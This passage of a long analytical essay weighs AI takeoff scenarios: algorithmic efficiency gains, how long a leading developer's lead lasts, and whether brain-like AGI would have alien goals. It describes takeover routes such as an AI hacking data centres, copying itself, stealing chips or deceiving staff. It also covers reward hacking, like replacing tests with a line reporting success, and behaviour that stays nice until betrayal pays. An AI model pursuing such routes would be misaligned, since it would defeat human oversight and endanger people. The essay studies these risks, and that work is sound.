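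Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute. The reducible error is the error beyond the minimum that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. Each design has its own constants, A and α. α determines how quickly extra compute lowers the reducible error, and was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

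The small difference in exponents greatly changes the compute needed to reduce error. To halve its reducible error, a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, and an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. In the table, one unit is the compute the transformer needs to reach an error of 3.4.

| Reducible error | Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute | Transformer's advantage |
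|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 times |
| 2.5 | 27 | 790 | 29 times |
| 1.7 (from the fitted curves) | 1,700 | 240,000 | about 140 times |

Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 models gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, and this gain also grows with scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,400, within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate that Gundlach's group set out to explain.

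On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was one idea, the transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs grew as companies bought more chips. Even if nobody improves the algorithm, the measured efficiency of ever larger transformers rises by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays flat when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

The transformer's effect was gradual because compute grew gradually. If researchers had discovered it only in 2023, when the data centres already existed, a gain of more than a thousandfold (352 × 3.7) could, on these figures, have come almost at once. This is the strongest evidence from AI's history that a hardware overhang could make the gains from a new method sudden.

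The size of the effect is uncertain. Ho points out in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the experiments stopped below 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimate relies on "heroically extrapolating" across five powers of ten. By Gundlach's own calculation, changing the difference between the two values of α by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to think the share of scale-dependent gains is even larger. Gundlach counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Other researchers have estimated sevenfold or twentyfold gains that keep growing with compute. But according to one paper that Forethought cites, filtering the training text helps small models and eventually harms large ones. A successor's advantage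 could likewise grow, stay constant or shrink as developers scaled it up, and we can't tell which from the transformer's history.

### How quickly a method reaches its limit

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes cites Gundlach's results to support his suspicion that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a method allows. The opposing view is that many improvements always remain, that together they would raise efficiency by several powers of ten, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes loosely associates his view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except AI, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in three years.

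Byrnes estimates that post-transformer improvements to the core learning method have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineers also work constantly to keep chips busy, but a chip can't be more than 100% busy. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a higher rate of about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some higher estimates, including Amodei's, count the work of keeping chips busy twice. If a company buys more chips and they spend more time waiting for one another, fixing that problem only makes the extra compute usable.

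He checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

A fivefold gain over seven years is only about 26% a year. Byrnes chose the four factors himself and did not check them in detail, so nanochat is consistent with his account but does not confirm it.

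An experiment supports his emphasis on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 operations, newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, but the two together gave only about a 15-fold gain. Patel and Han caution that their models were tiny, that larger models may benefit less from careful filtering, and that many recipe changes were useful mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

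Byrnes sees this history as evidence for a sudden takeoff, because getting from the first impressive version of a new method to its mature form would take little work. One reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if software gains run out early, AI systems that automate AI research will soon have little left to improve, and takeoff won't happen until there are more chips.

The two conclusions are compatible. What Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would be low just after the discovery and would rise steeply as the method approached its limit. Takeoff would be sudden if superintelligence lay below that limit and slow if it lay above. We can't infer where another method's limit would be from the limits of language models.

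Byrnes's figures are also unsettled. A critic pointed out that Gundlach's group had tested about six innovations, while recent Chinese models use dozens more, one of which may double efficiency by itself. A member of the group replied that their study covers only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes, who had put the improvement since the transformer at three- to fivefold, then raised his estimate to tenfold.

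### Estimates of yearly progress

Estimates of how fast language models become more efficient vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of ability to compare the compute of equally capable models from different years. These direct comparisons gave a typical efficiency gain of about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to remove the thousandfold inefficiency that Greenblatt thinks an early version of a new method might have.

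| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, rebuilt from separate innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 9 |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many tests, mostly reflecting pretraining | 6 to 10 times | 3 to 4 |
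| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 3 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

MIRI estimated how quickly models need less compute to reach a given level of ability. For each level, it fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. But the estimate is about twofold a year for one level and 30,000-fold for another, which Ho thinks undermines trust in the method. Critics also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had inflated the result. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44-fold but did not change the median.

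A more basic problem with the estimate is that a company can catch up by learning from the leader. Distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers, can save much of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability using 3% of its training compute. Developers are also more likely to have trained later models for the tests themselves. The estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon rivals will match a new system, but it overstates how fast the best systems improve. The first system of a new kind would have no predecessor to copy, although it might learn something from language models.

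None of these rates is adjusted for the number of researchers involved. Byrnes predicts 0 to 30 person-years of work after the first impressive results, and testing that prediction against a yearly rate requires knowing how many people would be working on the new method and how good their tools would be.

### Rivals that match the transformer

Researchers have designed many alternatives to the transformer since 2017, including xLSTM, a modernised LSTM. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. In xLSTM, the work only doubles. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two designs over a range of training compute and found xLSTM competitive.

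Companies have also mixed the designs. According to the blogger Dubach, AI21's Jamba uses the transformer's mechanism in only one of every eight layers and produces text about three times as fast as a comparable model, at similar quality. Yet Raschka found in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable models with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, were still transformers.

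In the discussion of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter took this parity as a sign that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If so, a much better algorithm may not exist. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could come from the overall approach these designs share.

The evidence fits both views equally well. All these systems learn to predict the same kinds of text, and their developers train them in much the same way, by repeatedly adjusting parameters to reduce error, so their similar abilities are unsurprising whether or not a better way of learning exists. The similarity does support Byrnes's narrower claim that researchers soon come close to the limit of a given approach. To test whether that limit applies more widely, someone would have to build a system that learns differently and compare it with a language model at equal compute.

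Such a comparison could also put a new design at an unfair disadvantage. Gundlach's group notes that researchers needed many years to learn how to scale transformers well and that another design might take similar effort. Chip makers have also adapted their products to transformers. A new design that only matched transformers under these conditions might have more potential than its scores suggested.

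### Whether a small team would notice

If a new method's advantage appeared only at scale, the small group in Byrnes's scenario might test it, see nothing special and give up. Gundlach's group even allows for algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. It offered little benefit to the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. In tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three innovations that work at any scale together made training only about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates that innovations which need large-scale compute have produced about 99% of the total gain.

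Large companies can miss such effects too. Until 2022 they put too much of their compute into bigger models and too little into training on more text. Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The transformer, however, would have been hard to overlook. At 10^15 operations, a tiny amount of compute, it was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM. A small team could have seen that this advantage grew with compute, since Gundlach's group measured how both architectures scaled in three days on eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, similarly argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers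 have.

The amount of computation available to a small team has grown as well. Gundlach uses 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the compute of a notable model in 2023. Ten H100s, the hardware Byrnes considers likely for his small group, could complete one attempt at that scale in about 15 days at full speed. The group could therefore detect an advantage that appeared at or below that scale. To detect one that appeared only at 10^25 operations, it would have to run the same chips for more than 30 years.

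A small team could build Byrnes's brain-like system if his estimate of the compute it needs is right. But rivals with more chips could more easily recognise the same method. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. In that world, someone who built a very bad transformer might get a hundredfold advantage over LSTMs instead of a thousandfold one, and the advantage would still be obvious. A company that tried many unusual ideas on a large cluster could find such a method with less skill and luck than a small team would need.

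## Whether one project or system would end up far ahead

The first developer to find a new method might not keep it to itself long enough to matter. The old scenario also merged two events, a developer getting far ahead of its rivals and an AI system gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else. In the basement story, both events happen together because the leading team loses control of the only powerful system.

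One project could also get far ahead without one system doing so, or the reverse. A company two years ahead might keep control of its systems, and then the company or its government would hold the advantage. Even if ten companies were level, one system might come to dominate by breaking into the other companies' data centres and running copies of itself there. Copies that share a goal and cooperate count as one system.

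Byrnes mainly predicts that one system, rather than one project, would end up far ahead. He expects that once researchers have developed a brain-like method, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence from scratch, because a few chips would be enough. Yet he sees no realistic way to stop some system from gaining a decisive advantage. That system might not use its advantage to rule. If it meant well, it might secure the world's data centres against other AIs and then delete itself, or hand its power to a person or an institution. But at some point everything would depend on that one system's goals.

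These two expectations are compatible if the transition is short. Tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence after the method had spread, and almost all of them would be too late if the first system needed only weeks to become superintelligent. But low cost also makes copying faster. If one training run takes two weeks on ten chips, a rival that learns the missing idea can catch up almost at once. Byrnes also expects the early research to appear openly, as papers and code for small models, so rivals might already have most of what they need.

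### Who gains from a more efficient method

When a method becomes more efficient, it has two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe with a simple function:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. Training a network to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Many more people could then afford that accuracy, but anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could do better.

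Suppose first that the new method is cheap and everyone has it. On Byrnes's estimate of the compute required, a large company could put about 5,000 times as much into a single system as the smallest group able to build one. Greenblatt's cautious guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. The company's advantage would then be

1.2 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 4.4 standard deviations

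which is almost the distance he puts between a median person and the best in the world. Thousands of groups would have human-level systems, and a few companies would have something far stronger.

The access effect would dominate only if performance had a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves them, and small developers have caught up. Byrnes thinks AI has a lot of room to improve beyond human level, which implies that any ceiling is far off.

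A small team can therefore lead only while it alone has the method, and it would lose its lead soon after a large company learned it. A large company's training run might use 10^26 operations, about 7,700 times what ten H100 chips can do in 15 days. To stay ahead with those ten chips, the team would need a method more than 7,700 times as efficient as the company's. Byrnes's method would easily meet this condition, since he thinks no amount of compute would let language models do what it does.

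If the first working successor to language models needs a large cluster, only the best-funded companies will have it for some time. A developer with a hundredth of their compute has to wait for a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year and two years if they improve tenfold. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to face little or perhaps no competition during such a period. However, several companies own clusters of similar size, so the likely result is a small group of leaders.

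A method whose advantage grows with scale favours large companies even more. On Gundlach's curves, a developer with 27 times a rival's compute would have had a reducible error about 20% lower than the rival's if both used LSTMs, and 26% lower if both used transformers. Forethought suspects that the advantage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also grows with scale, because small models usually succeed too rarely to learn much, but nobody has measured this properly. If the same is true of the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would learn from experience, a small team would be at a serious disadvantage.

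### How long a lead has to last

Let L be the leader's lead, measured from the day it has a clearly impressive version of the new method to the day the next developer has one. Let T be the time it takes to get from that version to superintelligence. The leader finishes after T months, and the follower starts after L months, so the leader finishes before the follower has started only if

T < L

The table shows this for a lead of six months. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the takeoff is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute at a steady exponential rate. When the takeoff time T is longer than the lead L, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1,000^(L/T) when it finishes.

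| Takeoff time (T) | When the leader finishes | Follower's progress at that point | Leader's advantage, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months before the follower starts | None | 1,000 or more |
| 12 months | 6 months after the follower starts | Half of the takeoff time | 32 |
| 24 months | 18 months after the follower starts | Three quarters of the takeoff time | 5.6 |

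At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the advantages in the last two rows amount to 1.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. Gaps of this size are found between able people, and a leader with such an advantage would have to take its rivals into account.

But if AI systems increasingly do the research, progress speeds up towards the end and the follower is further behind than the table shows. A rival that steals the finished system's parameters, however, catches up immediately if it has the chips to run them.

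In every row, the follower finishes six months after the leader if it moves at the same pace. The leader therefore has the only superintelligence for six months, even if the takeoff lasts two years. A takeoff shorter than the lead makes dominance easier but is not required for it. Whether the leader becomes dominant depends on what a superintelligence can do in six months against rivals that have made none, half or three quarters of the same progress.

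Pilz and colleagues give a reason why even the smallest of these advantages might be enough. In some competitions, people gain only by outperforming an opponent, and a tiny lead can bring most of the reward, as when one trading firm's computers are slightly faster than another's. A struggle for control of the world would be this kind of competition. But a trading firm wins many small contests without destroying its rivals, whereas a system seeking a decisive advantage has to overcome opponents who may have weapons, armies and nearly equal AI.

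### How quickly rivals have caught up

The leading companies have recently been only weeks apart. On Epoch AI's general index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later and scored 153.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed both in February, 79 days after Google's release. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order is uncertain.

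Large jumps have not produced long leads either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two of the largest jumps AISI has recorded came in the same month, April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, to see how fast an ability reaches developers with fewer resources. Developers of open-weight models usually have less compute and worse data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had a given score to the day the parameters of an open-weight model with an equal score became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates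 the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives another estimate, as does *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, October 2025 | 3 months |
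| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Five major open-weight releases, 2024–2026 | 64 to 175 days |
| AISI | Attacks on computer systems, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Attacks on computer systems, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
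| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, 4 to 14 in all |

The difference between public and private questions suggests that followers match the leaders' scores sooner than they match their ability. AISI found a similar pattern, though on fewer tests. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

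Such lags matter less when progress is slow. According to Mozilla, the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). During a takeoff lasting a few months, the same lag would cover most of the distance from an ordinary system to a superintelligence.

These figures probably understate the lead of a developer with a new method. They count from a model's release, but OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, as Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post for Redwood Research. Buck also points out that open-weight developers probably rely heavily on distillation, which hides how far behind their own methods are. A follower cannot distil an unreleased system, and Byrnes's central guess is that nobody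 will release the new kind of system before it becomes a superintelligence.

The closest recent precedent for a new method is the reasoning model. OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023 and kept it secret for about ten months, until it released o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Raschka puts the gap between the closed models and R1 at 130 days. R1 therefore came about four months after DeepSeek could see OpenAI's result, but about fourteen months after the method first worked inside OpenAI.

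L for this case is somewhere between four and fourteen months, because Q* may not have been impressive enough at first to count as the starting point. Byrnes considers takeoffs of zero to two years possible, and a lead of four to fourteen months is longer than the shorter ones. It overlaps only the lower end of Greenblatt's range of six months to a few years. DeepSeek also had the advantage of adding a new kind of training to a language model it already knew how to build. A company that had to learn an unfamiliar method might need longer.

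### How well a method stays secret

Important ideas in AI are often small, which makes them hard to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for the research organisation RAND. Some thought an idea as valuable as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, claimed that spies could learn the secrets of the "next paradigm" at any party in San Francisco. There, the phrase referred to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, not a replacement for language models.

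OpenAI's ten months of secrecy about o1 count against the strongest version of this claim. Buck estimates that working inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, at least for someone well connected who wants to make AI safer. He rates technical methods as the least important part of that advantage. Companies also make the same discoveries independently. OpenAI and Anthropic already knew how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on when DeepMind published the result in 2022. But OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals knew about training models to reason, so companies can misjudge their own lead.

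How long a secret lasts also depends on what outsiders can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which leaves no visible trace, with the idea of a reasoning model, which anyone can notice and try to copy. Some ideas give their owner an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A small group with no product would reveal very little, and few people would know the secret. However, it is unlikely to have the defences needed against a determined government. At the highest levels of security, these include isolated buildings, vetted staff and limits on travel.

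A leaked method is useful only to someone with the chips and skills to use it. A leak would therefore be most serious in the case Byrnes describes, where almost anyone could afford to run the method. If the method needed a huge cluster, a leak would help only the few companies and governments that had one, and they would be the leader's closest rivals.

Competition currently pushes companies to release new models soon after finishing them. Buck expects this to change if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it ahead, since it could then keep its best models for itself. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader could use its stronger models to find further improvements in chips and algorithms. Estimates of L based on ordinary competition would then be too low for the takeoff, when the size of the lead matters most.

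### Unused chances to gain power

A lead becomes a decisive advantage only if the system can turn its ability into power before anyone stops it. Byrnes discusses this in terms of "free energy", Yudkowsky and Christiano's expression for opportunities to gain money or influence that nobody has yet taken. Examples include chips that nobody has hacked or properly secured, and people a skilled manipulator could win over because nobody has reached them first or taught them to resist.

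The amount of free energy, or unexploited opportunity, depends on the ability of whoever is looking for it. A superintelligence may find large, easy profits in a stock market where an ordinary investor finds none. Byrnes therefore thinks that a much more capable system would create a huge number of opportunities at once, and that the first system to use them would grow stronger by doing so. For example, a system that stole some chips could use them to work out how to steal more.

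Christiano suggested that well-behaved AI systems already in wide use could take the profitable opportunities and close the security holes, leaving less for a hostile newcomer to exploit. Language models might do this even if they never become AGI, and there is some evidence that they have started. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after the launch of Claude Mythos and treats it as a sign that AI is finding such flaws at scale. Once developers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, even a much more intelligent system can't exploit that flaw.

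Installing the fix takes time, however, and a published fix shows attackers where the hole is. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, and that a victim had to click only once. Better models can thus add to free energy for a time while they reduce it overall, and the world is safer only if updates reach users faster than attackers can study them.

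Byrnes has a more general answer to Christiano. Even if mediocre AI systems spread around the world for five years before a superintelligence appeared, he thinks the superintelligence could still outbid them, defeat them or invent technology that they could not. If there were three or five stages between today's world and superintelligence instead of two, he expects at least one would still be a large enough jump for the newest system to defeat everything before it.

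This answer is convincing for opportunities that weaker systems cannot recognise, such as an unknown way to make weapons, because language models cannot use them up or guard against them. It is less convincing for opportunities that weaker systems can find and remove. If they had removed every exploitable flaw from a data centre, a superintelligence could not hack it any more than a human could, though it might still bribe or deceive the staff.

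Byrnes's argument about stages also depends on how far apart the leading developers are. The newest system would have to defeat the second newest as well as the older ones in general use. In the table's two-year takeoff, the leader's advantage is equivalent to 5.6 times as much compute, and the follower's system could protect many of the same chips and bid for the same resources. In a three-month takeoff, the strongest defenders would be language models, which on Byrnes's assumptions lack whatever makes the new system powerful.

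Some readers of Byrnes's essay thought the main uncertainty was logistics. If a superintelligence could build tiny self-copying machines from local materials, it would not need long supply chains, and a lead of a few months might be enough. If it relied on mines, factories and power stations, it would need human cooperation for years, and rivals could finish their own systems in the meantime. Taking over existing chips through a network would be much faster than building new ones, so data centre security would matter most in the first months.

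## Whether the new systems' goals would be less human

If one system could overpower all the others, people's future would depend on its goals. Language models made alien goals seem less likely because they learn from human text. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that this reassurance would not apply to brain-like AGI, which would learn differently. He accepts that today's models are mostly as nice as they seem. But unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first, he expects brain-like AGI to pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people, including its own programmers, live or die.

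### Imitation and reward

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in text people wrote, and it then writes by outputting the words it predicts. Byrnes calls this conversion of observation into behavior "magical transmutation", because he thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Someone who listens to speech learns to predict sounds, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to convert the predictions into those commands. People do imitate one another, but only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

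Understanding someone's wishes does not supply the drives to fit in and to care about others, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man, Ahmed, stand in a queue. An observer with no social instincts learns that people in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody objects. This is useful if she already wants ice cream, but it gives her no new desire to queue and no concern for Ahmed. Most people would also notice that Ahmed looked sad, or that the queue was full of people they would rather not be seen with, because of their inborn social drives.

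Byrnes thinks a reinforcement learner would be in the same position as the observer without social instincts. Its aims would come from its reward, and it would treat human behaviour like any other fact about its surroundings. It would cooperate whenever cooperating served those aims. If cooperating served them in 95% of situations, he sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI that does something impressive, such as founding a successful company, must in practice either do what skilled people would do or search for actions that bring about a result it wants. A search uses any means available unless the programmers prevent it, so an aim such as "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying".

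People are a counterexample, because Byrnes thinks they too learn by reinforcement, yet most of them are not ruthless. He attributes this to evolved social drives. Psychopaths give his view some support, since they can reason well without caring about others, and therapy meant to teach them empathy may only make them better at faking it. This is good evidence that intelligence does not produce kindness on its own, but weaker evidence about how an artificial system would turn out, because programmers could choose a reward unlike any that evolution tried.

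### Where a language model's ability comes from

The argument from human text applies to a language model only as far as that text shapes the model's behavior. Byrnes illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof, guessing how likely a model is to produce it correctly after each stage of training.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10^−50 | | |
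| Pretraining on text | 0.1% | 10^47 times | 47 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 10 times | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 30 times | 1.5 |

Pretraining's share of the total improvement, measured in powers of ten, is

47 / (47 + 1 + 1.5) ≈ 95%

On these figures, pretraining narrows the possible outputs nearly all the way to the proof, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to do something it could already do occasionally. Byrnes adds that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters much less than pretraining does. Developers who train on ratings often penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained state, and training on checkable answers uses most of its compute to generate attempts and little to update the model.

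Pretraining's percentage share of the improvement means less than it seems to, because it depends on the starting figure. If a model chose 1,000 tokens at random from a list of 100,000, the chance of producing any particular text would be 10^−5,000. Measured from there, pretraining's share would be 99.95%, but most of that improvement would be learning to write sentences. A mathematician using the model cares far more about the step from 0.1% to 30%.

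The calculation is even less reassuring about goals. If reinforcement learning can raise the chance of a correct proof from 1% to 30%, it can equally amplify a habit of cheating that the model picked up from human text. A model could therefore get nearly all its ability from people while the reward determines which goals it usually pursues.

Byrnes allows for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably nice, 2% is nice only until betrayal becomes advantageous, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the rude or incoherent behaviour, leaving about 97% and 3%. It cannot change the ratio between the two kinds of nice behaviour, because they look the same to the raters. Training on difficult tasks then favours whatever succeeds, which may include deception. Byrnes suggests treating this as an exchange rate between competence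 gained and trustworthiness lost. Developers can improve the rate by fixing tests that reward cheating, but he does not know whether they can eliminate the loss.

A brain-like system that did not imitate text would have no reliably nice behaviour to start with. Byrnes also thinks that the heavy reinforcement learning needed to make a language model superintelligent would remove most of the protection it gets from imitating text. Alien goals could therefore arise with or without a paradigm shift.

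One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that a language model might become goal-directed while keeping human-like goals, because it would start from human behaviour. Byrnes replied that if such models had to develop science by themselves for centuries, the influence of pretraining would gradually fade. Even if so, a takeover could happen in a model's first months, when it would still have most of what it learned from people. We would need experiments to find out how quickly reward replaces human habits.

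### How a reward can produce the wrong aims

One old worry was that an AI would follow its instructions literally, in ways its designers didn't intend. A program that was supposed to avoid losing at Tetris paused the game forever, and a boat in a racing game went in circles because that kept earning it points. Language models made this kind of failure seem outdated. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that it will return, because a brain-like system's reward would be computed by code, without common-sense judgment. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may replace them with a line that reports success.

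The natural remedy is to train a second network to recognise good behaviour and use its score as the reward. Developers already do something like this with human ratings. Byrnes thinks it works because they train only lightly on that reward. When they train a language model hard for a high score, it produces nonsense that the judging network scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. This is harmless because the model has become less capable. A brain-like system would have to get all its competence from the reward, so light training would not be an option, and the system could exploit a mistake in the judging network intelligently. A network that judges only behaviour also can't distinguish a system that avoids doing harm from one that avoids getting caught.

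In the other failure, the system's aims generalize wrongly. Many reinforcement learners choose between plans with a value function, the learned estimate of future reward that Sutskever emphasises. Training makes this estimate accurate for familiar situations, but it may be badly wrong for a new kind of plan. Usually the system carries out the plan, receives less reward than predicted and corrects the estimate. The correction comes too late if the plan was for the system to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

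Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their brains would find it highly rewarding, because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who relied on the reward to predict a system's behaviour would be alarmed if the system did the same.

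He thinks other researchers overestimate how often goals will generalize wrongly in a system that never stops learning. Each action immediately gives the system new evidence, so the problem mainly affects irreversible actions and experiences the system deliberately avoids. But these include the actions that matter most in a takeover.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), AI researcher Alex Turner argues that people wrongly assume reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. He says reward changes a network's habits, and the network need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. This is a good objection to treating every reinforcement learner as a single-minded maximiser. It is weaker against Byrnes's main claim, which requires only that the system's aims come from its history of rewards and that nothing in that history makes it care about people.

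### What the designers propose

In the talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun said his systems will be "controllable and safe by design", whereas developers try to make language models safe by fine-tuning them. His planner looks for actions that minimise an objective function, part of which its programmers fix permanently so that learning cannot alter it. In his 2022 paper, he suggests including hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human suffering. He also argues that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate.

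In a 2023 reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that a system can seek power without wanting to dominate. A robot that needs electricity, and thinks people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of the charger. Similar reasoning applies to almost any long-term aim, even a seemingly harmless one such as designing a better solar cell.

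The paper does not explain how to calculate the social part of the cost, so Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and that a network trained to predict their ratings would become part of the fixed cost. Such a network might give a perfect score to frames of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, deliriously thanking the robot. The robot might also find that films with certain strange textures score even higher. Making the network permanent would not help, because the robot's planner would search for situations the raters never saw.

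Byrnes's objection is strongest for open-ended objectives. A robot that stops when a scene matches a picture has little reason to take over anything, and engineers can test a limit on how hard its arm may push. A machine that runs a research programme for years needs a much broader objective, and LeCun has not shown how to write a safe one. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might address these problems.

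Silver and Sutton rely on users' feedback to correct the reward over time. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would detect people's concern, and the reward would change long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods, and say that moving away from human ways of thinking may make the agents harder to understand.

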